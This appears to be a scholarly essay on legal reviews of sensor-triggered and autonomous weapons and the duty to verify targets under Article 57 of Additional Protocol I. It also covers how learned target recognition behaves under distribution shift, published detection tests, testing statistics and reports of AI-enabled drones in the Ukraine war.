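The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that other states outside the Protocol also review weapons. According to Jevglevskaja, Israel first described its approach publicly in 2016, and India has been sceptical of such reviews. The ICRC argues that every state has to review its weapons because it cannot otherwise be sure of obeying the rules that bind it. Scholars are still examining whether customary law requires reviews. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) examines this question for weapons that use AI.

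Much less is known about what reviewers decided. Neither the ICRC's guide nor Boulanin's survey reports the outcome of a review of any mine, sensor-fuzed shell or loitering munition in these seven countries, and neither names a weapon of any kind that a review changed or stopped. Both works are about procedure, so the lack of examples does not show that reviewers approve everything or that no review is public.

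Swedish agencies must report all weapon projects to the delegation, so there ought to be a file on the BONUS shell. But Sweden's purchase of BONUS does not show what the delegation asked about civilian vehicles, or whether it attached conditions. Similarly, Germany's purchase of SMArt 155 and the United Kingdom's purchase of Brimstone do not show what any review of those weapons covered.

Some states have changed or destroyed sensor-triggered weapons for legal reasons. Sweden removed the tripwires from one type of anti-vehicle mine, and Italy destroyed its MIFF mines. Both decisions relate to the dispute about what the Ottawa Convention covers, and it is unclear whether a weapons review influenced them.

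The ICRC says that public access laws cover legal reviews of weapons in at least four states (Australia, Belgium, Sweden and the United States), with exceptions for national security. For the United States, it cites a 2001 presentation in which Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, said that most reviews were unclassified and available under the Freedom of Information Act. Boulanin, whose 2015 paper drew on a seminar that American officials attended, says the American records are classified because they contain secret and proprietary information. Practice may have changed between 2001 and 2015, or the two accounts may describe different documents.

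States have no duty to publish their findings, but they must share their procedures with other parties to the Protocol. Boulanin hopes more such exchange will spread good practice. The campaign group Article 36 thinks autonomous weapons raise too many questions to leave to national reviews, given how few states carry them out, how little they disclose, and how differently they interpret the law. The secrecy is especially damaging because weapons can pass review so easily. If a review consists mostly of conditions on use, outsiders who cannot see them cannot judge whether they protect anyone or whether forces kept to them.

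### Four weapons under review

The table below analyses how a review would probably go and does not record any state's findings. It assumes that the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, Amended Protocol II and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It covers membership of the Ottawa Convention separately because that membership changes the result.

| Question | Pressure-fuzed anti-personnel mine | Tilt-rod anti-vehicle mine | BONUS shell | Radar-homing loitering munition |
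|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban it? | Yes for Ottawa parties. Otherwise Amended Protocol II restricts it. | Disputed among Ottawa parties, because a person can push the rod over. Otherwise no. | No. It meets all five conditions for exclusion from the cluster munitions ban. | No. No treaty deals with it specifically. |
| Does it cause superfluous injury? | Disputed. It maims, but armies claim a military purpose. | Probably not. The charge is meant to stop vehicles. | Probably not. The slug is meant to pierce armour. | Probably not. The target is equipment. |
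| Can users direct it at a military objective? | Only by choosing and guarding the ground. A footstep does not reveal status. | Only by choosing and guarding the ground. Walkers and buses can both set it off. | Yes, if gunners have recently located military vehicles. | Yes. Few civilian transmitters resemble the listed radars. |
| Can users limit its effects? | Only with a guarded fence or a mechanism that ends its life. | Only with a guarded fence or a mechanism that ends its life. | Largely. It searches a small area for seconds, but may leave duds. | Yes, if planners set a firm area and time. |
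| What evidence matters most? | Whether the army really guards its minefields | The force needed to tip the rod | How often it attacks civilian lorries and buses | Which civilian radars match the library |
| Likely result | Rejection for Ottawa parties. Otherwise approval for guarded or short-lived minefields. | A demand for a different fuze, or approval for guarded areas only | Approval, on condition that gunners have recent information about traffic | Approval, with limits on the search area and on what enters the library |

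None of the four is likely to cause environmental damage that is widespread, long-term and severe.

A reviewer in a state outside the Ottawa Convention would learn little from more tests of an anti-personnel mine's trigger, because it is already known to fire on civilians. Approval depends on whether the army will maintain the fence that keeps civilians out of the minefield. If the army's doctrine is to scatter mines by rocket in front of an advancing enemy, a guarded border strip is not the expected use, and the reviewer should not base approval on it.

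Two competent lawyers could disagree about the tilt-rod mine, as Canada and the United Kingdom did about the treaty, but they would have less reason to disagree about the remedy. In 2001 several of the experts suggested a combination of sensors that ignores people on foot. This would remove the main legal objection without giving up the mine's military purpose. A review can achieve this kind of change cheaply at the design stage, but only at great expense once thousands of mines are in storage.

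The BONUS shell is likely to pass a legal review. Boulanin, drawing on the ICRC, says lawyers consider sensor-fuzed munitions lawful only in certain circumstances, usually simple surroundings where civilians are unlikely to be present. That supports attaching a condition about civilian traffic to the shell's approval. Reviewers would need the maker's unpublished figures on mistaken targets to decide how strict the condition should be.

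Of the four weapons, the radar-homing munition has the strongest case for approval. Reviewers can approve it for use against a type of radar, but they cannot know where each radar will be, so whoever launches it must still weigh the danger to people nearby.

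## Can a target be verified as a class, or only one by one?

Even after an army's lawyers have approved a weapon, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to verify the target of each attack. They must check, as far as feasible, that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives and not under special protection. A soldier who aims a laser-guided missile can point to the objective, but an officer who launches a Harpy knows only that it will attack hostile radars in a certain area over the next few hours. The officer doesn't know which radar it will hit, or whether there is one to hit. The officer has checked a class of objects, while the treaty refers to the particular objects under attack.

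### Four tasks in one duty

Sari divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information about a possible target, assesses how reliable the information is, and decides whether the target is legally a military objective. The last task, which Sari calls individuation, is to confirm that the object about to be struck is the one the information describes. Suppose a drone operator reports a tank in an orchard. Staff officers compare the report with a second source, and a legal adviser agrees that an enemy tank is a lawful target. The crew about to fire must still check that the vehicle in its sights is the tank and not a tractor parked nearby.

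Sari's central claim is that the duty applies to the specific person or object that will be struck. The wording of the duty and its drafting history both support this. The ICRC's draft rules of 1958 already required attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified". The American manual on the law of war directs attackers to confirm that the object of attack is the intended target, and Norway's directs them to locate "the right person". International judges reasoned similarly in the 2009 appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. They refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place, and looked instead at the status of the people targeted in particular incidents.

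These authorities make it hard to argue that attackers need only verify a category of target. They are weaker evidence about who must make the final check, because Milošević's forces were not using weapons that selected their own targets.

The duty to verify also continues until the strike. The British manual tells commanders to keep reviewing their target lists, because an enemy headquarters may stop being a military objective once the unit moves. In NATO practice, staff may approve a target from a file weeks ahead, but the crew must still positively identify it before firing. Sari concludes that verification is complete only when someone or something has identified the individual target. If the weapon selects the target, identification happens after launch, so the person launching it cannot complete the duty beforehand.

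### What people do and what the weapon does

Sari compares the Harpy with an arrangement modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with a camera and trained software. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says the pilot normally assigns a particular target to each bomb. Sari instead imagines the munition searching an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns and choosing among those it finds.

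| Task | Harpy | Munition modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area and compile the library of radar signatures. The weapon detects emissions. | People choose the area and build the target profiles. The weapon searches for candidates. |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be. The weapon compares each emission with the library. | People set how close a match must be. The weapon compares each candidate with learned features. |
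| Deciding legal status | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each kind of target |
| Fixing the individual target | The weapon, when it finds a match. It aborts if the radar stops transmitting. | The weapon, which ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before it strikes |

The second munition does more of the verification. A hostile radar signal defines the Harpy's class of targets, whereas a vehicle's appearance on camera is only indirect evidence that it is a self-propelled gun. The second munition also has to keep track of the right vehicle between choosing it and striking it.

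Sari's treatment of legal status fits awkwardly with the claim that verification concerns specific objects. Deciding before launch that a class is military does not fully settle the status of each member at the moment of the strike. This matters little for air-defence radars, which are military by nature, but it would matter a lot for lorries, whose status depends on what they are carrying that day. Sari's division of labour therefore works best for classes whose members rarely change status.

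Other duties depend on knowing the individual target. Nobody can properly weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage without knowing where the target is and who is nearby. Sari sees three ways to handle this after launch. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which is beyond current systems. Or it can break off whenever civilians or their property might be harmed, which greatly limits its usefulness. The Harpy could not break off in this way because its receiver detects only radars.

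### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may carry out technical tasks, but users must complete the legal assessment before activating the weapon.

Sari objects that the technical and legal tasks overlap. A weapon that compares a signal with its library is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both parts of the legal duty. There is also no individual target to assess when the weapon is activated. If only people may verify targets, and must verify each one individually, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it would ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

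Sari adds another objection in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. The ICRC says that an attack begins at activation and that attackers should keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible. But while a Harpy searches unsupervised, only the Harpy itself can gather that information.

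The ICRC has a good reply to the point that there is nothing to assess at activation. If users have established that everything in the area that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, they have established it for whichever object the weapon strikes, without needing to know which one that will be. The limits the ICRC wants on targets, area and time are meant to make such a complete check possible. Its position on advance classification is also less absolute than Sari's summary suggests. The ICRC rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects as military, but makes a partial exception for military objectives by nature, the only targets it would allow autonomous weapons to attack.

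This reply fails when the check is incomplete. If users only expect few civilian vehicles in the area, they are relying on the sensor not to trigger an attack on any that enter. The sensor then performs part of the verification, even if the ICRC would call its function technical.

The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. Sari argues that Article 57 places duties on people without reserving every task to them, but accepts that people must verify targets where they feasibly can and would do it better, other things being equal. Sari would let a machine do all four tasks only if it can meet the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse attackers from a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. Under either view, a crew may have to use a munition with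 a video link if it could do so just as easily.

### Verifying a class within a limited place and time

The United States has defended verification by class for weapons that include mines. Its paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a commander who expects a tank attack and lays anti-tank mines at a mountain pass. The commander can act lawfully without knowing of any specific tank. The paper adds that merely activating a weapon might not be an "attack".

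The American paper offers two ways to satisfy the principle of distinction. The commander can intend to strike a kind of military objective, such as incoming missiles, with a weapon that selects such objectives reliably enough, or can treat the area itself as the military objective and use the weapon against it. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) repeats both options.

The argument for verifying targets as a class is serious because commanders have always had to act on incomplete knowledge. If a commander has good evidence about what will enter a pass in the next hour and about what sets off the weapon, it is not obvious that identifying the individual tank would protect anyone further.

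The second option makes verification too easy. If the pass is the target, the commander verifies it by establishing its tactical value. A bus that hits a mine there is then not a mistaken target, and its passengers count as incidental harm, which the commander may accept if it is not excessive and no feasible precaution would have avoided it. But the mine destroys vehicles, not the pass. The Milošević judgment is also a warning against inferring the status of people from the status of a zone, although it concerned a besieged city rather than ground an army needed to block.

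### How sure an attacker must be

The ICRC's early drafts of Article 57 would have obliged attackers to ensure that their targets were military. The United Kingdom objected that this was unrealistic, and states settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify it. An attacker who makes an honest mistake after a proper check has therefore not broken the rule. The text does not specify how sure the attacker must be, and the national manuals that Sari compares differ on this.

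| Source | How sure the attacker must be | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Must seek more information even if there is only "slight doubt" | Close to 100% |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is military | No agreed figure |
| Norway | "More likely than not" that the target is lawful | Over 50% |
| United Kingdom | Gives the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | No agreed figure |
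| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond "mere speculation" | None, because it concerns a person's belief |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC's standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The French formula is the hardest to apply to a class, because it requires reasonable certainty about an entity defined by its function and location, first when staff analyse the target and again before any engagement. A vehicle that has not yet reached the minefield has no location to check. Sari prefers not to set a fixed level of certainty, and would require more when a mistake would be worse or the military advantage smaller.

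### Why a confidence score is not the attacker's certainty

Sari argues that recognition software applies the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt if it holds fire whenever its confidence score for a match falls below a suitable level. The ICRC replies that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective are hard to reduce entirely to a quantitative formula.

Norway's is the only national standard in the table that converts easily into a number. Even then, the number that matters is the chance that the object struck is a lawful target, which is different from the weapon's accuracy. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, gives an example that shows the difference. An imaginary loitering munition recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles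 but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. Suppose it meets b buses for every armoured vehicle. The chance that the thing it strikes is an armoured vehicle is then

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10·b)

| Buses for each armoured vehicle | Chance that a strike hits an armoured vehicle |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 9 | 52% |
| 10 | Just under 50% |
| 100 | 9% |

The munition meets Norway's standard with nine buses for each armoured vehicle but not with ten, even though its software and threshold are the same. To convert the legal standard into a setting for the weapon, a commander would need to estimate the local traffic and update the setting whenever the traffic changed. Under the American commentaries of 2020, commanders should consider how many civilians and military targets are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates, but as part of estimating civilian harm, not of identifying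 targets.

An average over a whole class can also hide periods when many strikes hit the wrong targets. Suppose that, over many launches, these munitions meet 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses at night, and 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses during the school run. About 91% of all strikes hit armoured vehicles, but the figure is 99% at night and just under 50% during the school run. An officer who verified the class for the whole day could claim to be 91% sure of every strike, even though about half the strikes during the school run would predictably hit buses. This is the best practical argument for individual verification, because a person checking each vehicle would also know the time of day.

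Trumbull argues that the law requires reasonable judgements, not certainty, and that a commander could make this weapon lawful to use by launching it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. A mistaken strike at night would probably not kill children, but an empty school bus is still a civilian object. Keeping the munition away from the schools where the buses are parked makes it less likely to attack one at all.

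Programming a legal standard into many weapons also changes its meaning. The Norwegian manual explains how a person should resolve doubt about a target. If an army set its munitions to attack whenever the chance that a target was lawful reached 51%, and every target were exactly at that threshold, it should expect 49 wrongful strikes in every hundred. Few governments would defend that policy, even if an officer could defend a single decision made at 51%.

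The score also reflects only what the sensor measures. Under the 2019 American paper, whether people may rely on a machine's assessment depends on its false positive rate, how urgent the decision is, and whether they weigh the assessment properly against other information. If the machine makes many mistakes, there is time to wait, and the context contradicts its assessment, they should look for more evidence before striking. An unsupervised munition cannot do this if the contradicting evidence is an intelligence report, because its sensor will never receive it.

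### A mine and a shell

Soldiers who mine a road can do the first three of Sari's tasks. They can watch the traffic, judge how far to trust reports of approaching armour, and conclude that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets. When a vehicle arrives, the mine's trigger responds to its weight or its steel. No person or machine checks whether the vehicle is enemy armour, unless the soldiers have already excluded everything else from the road.

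Sari distinguishes mines from autonomous weapons because mines react passively to whatever triggers them. That may justify leaving mines out of a definition of autonomous weapons, but Article 57 still applies to them because it covers attacks with any weapon. If verification requires identifying the individual target, it is never complete for a mine on an open road. Article 57 requires only feasible verification, but this only partly excuses the failure to identify the target. Soldiers cannot check a vehicle after they have left, but they might have been able to stay and fire a charge themselves.

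A mountain pass closed to civilians is a much better case. All three positions could accept anti-tank mines there, because the soldiers know that any vehicle that comes will be military. But one could be an army ambulance, which is specially protected, and a pressure plate cannot distinguish it from other vehicles. To complete the check, the commander would also need good reason to believe that no ambulance will use the pass while the mines are live.

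A sensor-fuzed shell can pass the strictest test, individual verification, if the gunners can see what they are firing at. Suppose a drone shows them six enemy tanks in a field, with no other vehicles nearby. They do not know which two tanks the shell's submunitions will strike, but they have checked all six, so the submunitions only select among verified targets. US policy accordingly classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its operator has selected a "specific target group", and the draft text in the CCW talks has a similar exclusion.

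If the gunners instead fire at a place where someone reported tanks an hour ago, they have verified only a class. The tanks may have left and a farmer's lorry may have arrived, so the shell's sensors have to finish the verification. Under Sari's approach, the gunners could fire if the sensors are reliable enough and another look was not feasible. The ICRC would require them to know that nothing civilian in the area could trigger the submunitions. Under the American approach, the answer would depend on how often the sensors make mistakes and what traffic to expect. All three approaches therefore depend on knowing what else can set off the weapon.

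### Were the older weapons ever lawful?

The history of the treaties makes it hard to accept the strictest position, that a person must verify each target individually. Under that position, every mine laid on an open road and every Harpy sent to look for unknown radars involved a breach of Article 57. But in 1996, nearly two decades after adopting Additional Protocol I, states agreed on detailed rules for where and how to lay anti-vehicle mines. Many of these states were bound by Article 57, and they would have had little reason to regulate the practice if they thought it was always unlawful. Lawyers may use how states apply a treaty as evidence of what it means.

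But states' acceptance of a weapon does not establish that armies usually used it lawfully. The 1996 rules require soldiers to direct each mine at a military objective and to take feasible precautions. The ICRC can therefore say that mines were lawful where their users had excluded civilians, and that much of their actual use did not meet that condition.

Sari can defend the Harpy by treating its signal matching as the last step in verification. That defence does not work for a mine that fires under any heavy vehicle. To defend such a mine on an open road, Sari would have to argue that no better check was feasible, or that the special rules on mines displace the ordinary duty to verify targets.

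The United States can justify the older weapons most easily because it accepts verification by class, but this does not justify every minefield. An anti-vehicle mine on an ordinary bus route does not reliably select military vehicles, so the commander who laid it could not use the first American option. The commander would have to argue that the road itself was the target, that the expected deaths of bus passengers were not excessive, and that no feasible precaution would have prevented them.

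## What changes when target recognition is learned from data

Under any standard of verification, somebody has to know what else in the area can set off the weapon. An engineer can state the load at which a pressure plate fires, and a commander can work out from that figure that a bus will trigger it and a cyclist will not. With learned target recognition, nobody wrote down the triggering condition, so the weapon's developers have to find out by experiment what it responds to.

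### How a network acquires a target profile

Learned target recognition usually relies on a neural network, a program that turns an image into a label through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers used in those calculations, which are called weights. Engineers supply it with training data, typically thousands of images that people have labelled "tank", "lorry" and so on. The training program runs each image through the network, compares the result with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. After many rounds, the engineers stop the program and freeze the weights.

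A frozen network no longer learns, so the same image always produces the same result. Some designs could instead keep learning during use, but Lundgren and Wood write that such systems almost certainly could not undergo the testing an army needs before it fields a weapon.

The infrared detector in *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) has about 7 million weights. Together they make up its target profile, but no single weight stands for a gun barrel or a set of tracks, and a lawyer could not read them to learn whether a school bus matches. Moyes warned that developers who test a trigger only on armoured vehicles will not know what else will set it off. With a pressure plate, they could at least reason from how much a car weighs about whether it would set off the weapon.

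The target profile also depends on the labels in the training data. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) describes a test set of war footage from Telegram, X and YouTube that sorts vehicles into three military categories: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. A recogniser trained on those categories alone could classify a farmer's lorry only as a military vehicle.

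For each object, the network gives every category a confidence score and chooses the category with the highest score as the label. In many designs the scores must add up to 1, so if the only categories are tank, howitzer and army lorry, a picture of a bus still gets scores that total 1 across those three. A score of 0.95 for "tank" can therefore be treated as roughly a 95% chance that the object is a tank only if the developers have checked, on images like those the weapon will encounter, that about 95% of labels with that score are right.

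That check can fail when the weapon moves somewhere new. Training images come from particular places, seasons and cameras, and the images the weapon later encounters may differ from them. Engineers call any such difference distribution shift. If every tank in the training data stood in snow and every lorry on tarmac, a rule that only looked for snow would score perfectly on similar images but fail once the snow melted. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) list weather, image quality, surroundings and the appearance of the objects among the causes. The researchers, who work at Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, expect the problem to be worse for armies, because military images are expensive or impossible to collect and a small collection covers fewer conditions.

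Older triggers change too. For example, corroded detonators made a German mine fire below its standard load. But an engineer who understands springs and rust can usually predict whether a trigger will become more or less sensitive.

### Recognising the vehicle or the ground around it

Radar images provide the clearest evidence that a network can learn the wrong thing. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public American set of these images showing ten types of vehicle, including tanks, an army lorry and a bulldozer. Networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly.

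Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle's type 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so images of each type evidently share background features. A network trained on the vehicle without its surroundings scored 98.5%, which shows that the background is not necessary for a high score. However, the usual 99% score does not show how much of that accuracy comes from the background.

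Shaya then used a newer dataset, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. After training on images from sandstone and bare soil, the network correctly classified 96.8% of new images from those two settings, but only 22.8% of images from a factory, a town and woodland. Removing most of the background before training raised the lower figure to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

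A larger network that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new settings, scoring 16.8%. It outscored the ordinary network by 4 to 6 percentage points on the standard tests when the vehicle was removed from the images. Shaya tried only one such model, with one training method.

The experiment shows that a system can score excellently in one setting and very poorly in the next, and that the poor score could not be predicted from the excellent one. The figures do not measure the chance of confusing a bus with a tank, because telling 40 civilian models apart is much harder, and many of the mistakes were presumably between similar cars.

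### Tests in new conditions

Most of the other published tests use mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100. It rises when a detector finds more objects, names them correctly and places an accurate box around each, and falls when the detector reports objects that are not there. A large fall in mAP clearly indicates that a detector is performing worse, but the score is not the percentage of objects the detector gets right, and it cannot be converted into the chance of attacking a bus.

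Safdar and colleagues varied the distance to the target. Stein, Eker and colleagues tested camouflage (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues moved a detector between sets of infrared images from drones (*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, 2026).

| Test | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
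|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya, radar | Terrain | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Safdar and colleagues, infrared | Distance, from at most 2.5 km to 3 km | 99.6 mAP | 37.7 mAP |
| Stein and colleagues, photographs | Camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP |
| Eker and colleagues, infrared from drones | Another dataset with a similar view | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP |
| Eker and colleagues, infrared from drones | Another dataset from a much lower height | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP |

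Safdar and colleagues used US Army footage of four types of vehicle, including a T-72 tank, a pickup and an SUV, driving in circles in a desert. The footage has one short video of each vehicle at each distance by day and another by night, so at the distances used in training, the training and test images came from the same videos, which inflates the 99.6 score. At 3 km, only half a kilometre beyond the training distances, the score was 62.2 for the tank, 39.3 for the SUV and 16.3 for the pickup, and about 30% of the detector's T-72 identifications were wrong. The detector is a modified version of a 2020 design, and newer ones may be more accurate at longer distances.

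The camouflage test had 15 types of military vehicle, with 24 training photographs of each, but only seven types had photographs showing them camouflaged. The detector scored lowest on vehicles covered with foliage (54.1 mAP), followed by netting (60.4). It scored much higher on multi-spectral camouflage (75.4), which changes the surface more than the outline. Most of the pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained easy to see, so the detector mainly had difficulty naming the type. The test had no civilian vehicles, so it could not show whether branches on a lorry make it harder to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, which matters far more for distinction than mistaking one tank for another.

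Different training data can recover part of the loss. When Stein and colleagues added training images with camouflage painted on by software, the score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, without lowering the score on bare vehicles. Even drawing black bars across the training images raised the camouflage score to 62.6.

In the drone test, the familiar and new datasets may differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so a fairer comparison is with the same detector after it has also trained on real infrared images from the new setting. It then scored 67.5 in the similar setting and 52.3 in the different one, which implies that unfamiliarity had lowered its scores by about 17 and 27 points. Training on artificial infrared images, made from ordinary colour photographs of the new setting, recovered roughly half of the loss in each case. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) also used artificial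 images to improve aerial detection in new places, by 4% to 23% over training on the original place alone, in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project with the US Army Research Laboratory.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether armies could avoid collecting military images by using detectors that companies and universities have already trained on civilian ones. Their partners included the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They used 3,316 frames from 80 new videos, which they kept private so that no public model could have trained on them. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29 out of 100, even though it only had to find people and vehicles, without telling tanks from buses. Some of the errors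 that lowered the score were harmless, such as a detector's box leaving out a tank's gun barrel, but Liezenga and colleagues still conclude that training on military images remains essential.

Their videos contain Norwegian snow and French rain, but all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground-level footage from Norway, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the difficulty came from the weather rather than the camera position. Little has been published on how weather affects the recognition of military vehicles. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites a comparison by Gupta and colleagues in which training on bad-weather images generally worked better than cleaning up the images before detection. That comparison can help engineers choose a training method, but it does not give commanders an error rate for snowy conditions.

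Armies and manufacturers have private data and may have better systems than these. Military researchers are also trying to get more from the little data they have. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports meaningful gains from adapting an image generator with as few as eight real photographs of each vehicle. But performance fell with every change of conditions in the table, and none of those tests involved an opponent trying to deceive the sensor, as opponents in war do.

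### How many trials it takes

After n independent trials without an error, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. If there is one error, the bound is about 4.7/n, so a developer needs about 470 trials to support the same claim of 1%.

The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of images. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out, and so are successive video frames. The table assumes that the weapon makes no errors.

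| What the testers present | Independent trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different buses | 300 | 1% for buses |
| 30 examples each of ten kinds of false target | 30 for each kind | 9.5% for each kind |
| 3,000 frames from ten videos of buses | Perhaps as few as 10 | Up to 26% for buses |

Even 3,000 independent trials establish an error rate only for the conditions the testers sampled. The formula does not account for a change of terrain, so Shaya's network could have passed a very long test on bare soil and still failed in the first factory yard.

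Testers could count each setting as one trial. If they picked 30 districts at random from those where the weapon might be used, and it performed well in all of them, they could be 95% confident that it would perform badly in fewer than about one district in ten. By comparison, the European videos came from only two sites. Testers could instead examine each combination of conditions separately, but ten kinds of false target, four types of terrain and three kinds of weather make 120 combinations. At 300 trials each, they would need 36,000 trials to support a claimed error rate of 1% in each combination.

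A pressure plate needs far fewer tests than a learned recognition system because loads can be ordered by weight. If a plate does not fire under a steady load of 140 kg, it will not fire under 100 kg or 50 kg either, so one test covers every lighter object on the same ground. Images have no such order, so correctly rejecting one bus does not guarantee the right result for a similar bus with a roof rack.

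Simulation can supply some of the missing trials, but Hofmeijer and colleagues describe moving from artificial to real images as itself a difficult distribution shift. A reviewer would need evidence from real trials that success in the simulator predicts success outdoors.

### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

News reports use "AI drone" for quite different weapons. With some, a pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen and tracking software then steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Others search for a target and attack it without a person choosing it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first kind, "last mile targeting", from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and argue that criticisms of one type do not always apply to another.

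Only the drone that finds its own target is a sensor-triggered weapon. The pilot of a drone with a tracker chooses the individual vehicle and can check it before committing. A tracker can still fail, for instance by switching to another vehicle when the target passes behind trees, but the pilot does not rely on it to tell a tank from a bus. Some systems fall in between, drawing a box around a possible target and leaving the decision to the pilot.

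Both sides in the Ukraine war use learned software in their drones. Kakissis (2026) reported this for the American broadcaster NPR in October 2026, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, and Fuchs (2026) reported the same in an Austrian newspaper, in *KI am Schlachtfeld*. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, lists navigation, target recognition and course correction under jamming among the uses.

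Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is weaker. For Ukraine, the most direct account is Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, struck it, now without an operator"), from the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. But the enthusiastic user it quotes describes software that spots a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and puts a box around it. This software helps find the target, and the pilot could still make the decision to attack.

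Kryzhanivska (2026), in the specialist newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska relies on an investigation by two Ukrainian organisations, AIN and Molfar. These claims do not establish that the drones that struck Kyiv selected their own targets, because a drone can also use autonomous guidance to reach coordinates that a person entered.

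NPR is the strongest of these sources on the general trend, because it is an established outlet from outside the war. The soldiers who spoke to Radio Free Europe are closer to the weapons, but users may overstate what new equipment does. The newsletter's claim about Russian designs is second-hand and comes from the opposing side, which has reasons both to investigate carefully and to stress the threat. None of these sources gives an error rate. Better evidence would be recovered hardware and software examined by independent experts, or a complete record of launches.

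On the most cautious reading, pilots widely use learned recognition to help them find and hold targets, and both countries probably have some weapons that can complete an attack alone. It is unclear how often they let these weapons do so. Kakissis reports that President Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, which suggests that he did not think it was generally doing so in October 2026.

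The war may also be reducing the shortage of training data. Kryzhanivska cites analysts who think Russia has launched recent daytime drone attacks partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If so, Russia's recognition systems could perform better over Ukrainian cities than the published tests suggest. The improvement would not necessarily carry over to another country, or to the same cities in snow.

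### Might learning improve distinction?

A mine that fires under any load above 150 kg will destroy almost every loaded bus that drives over it. A learned recogniser that mistook one bus in ten for a tank would be dangerous, but it would spare the other nine, which the mine would have hit. Defenders of learned recognition have a strong argument, because older triggers respond to weight, steel or heat, which buses and tanks share, while an image also shows a tank's tracks, turret and gun.

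The published tests support this for familiar conditions. When the detector of Safdar and colleagues reported a T-72 at distances on which it had trained, it was right more than 99% of the time, in footage that also included pickups and SUVs. In Shaya's test with the background removed, a network classified ten types of vehicle, including tanks, an army lorry and a bulldozer, with 98.5% accuracy. No pressure plate or magnetic fuze could tell vehicles apart nearly as accurately. The comparison with sensor-fuzed shells is less certain, because they already check heat and shape and their error rates are secret. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing a learned recogniser with an older fuze on the same traffic.

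Learned target recognition could lose considerable accuracy in new terrain and still distinguish better than a mine, which detonates under almost every bus that drives over it. That advantage is easier to lose when the weapon searches a larger area. Armies lay mines at fixed points and fire sensor-fuzed shells at small areas, but users of a drone with good recognition are tempted to search a whole district. Even if its false target attack rate is lower, the drone can strike more civilian vehicles in total because it encounters many more of them.

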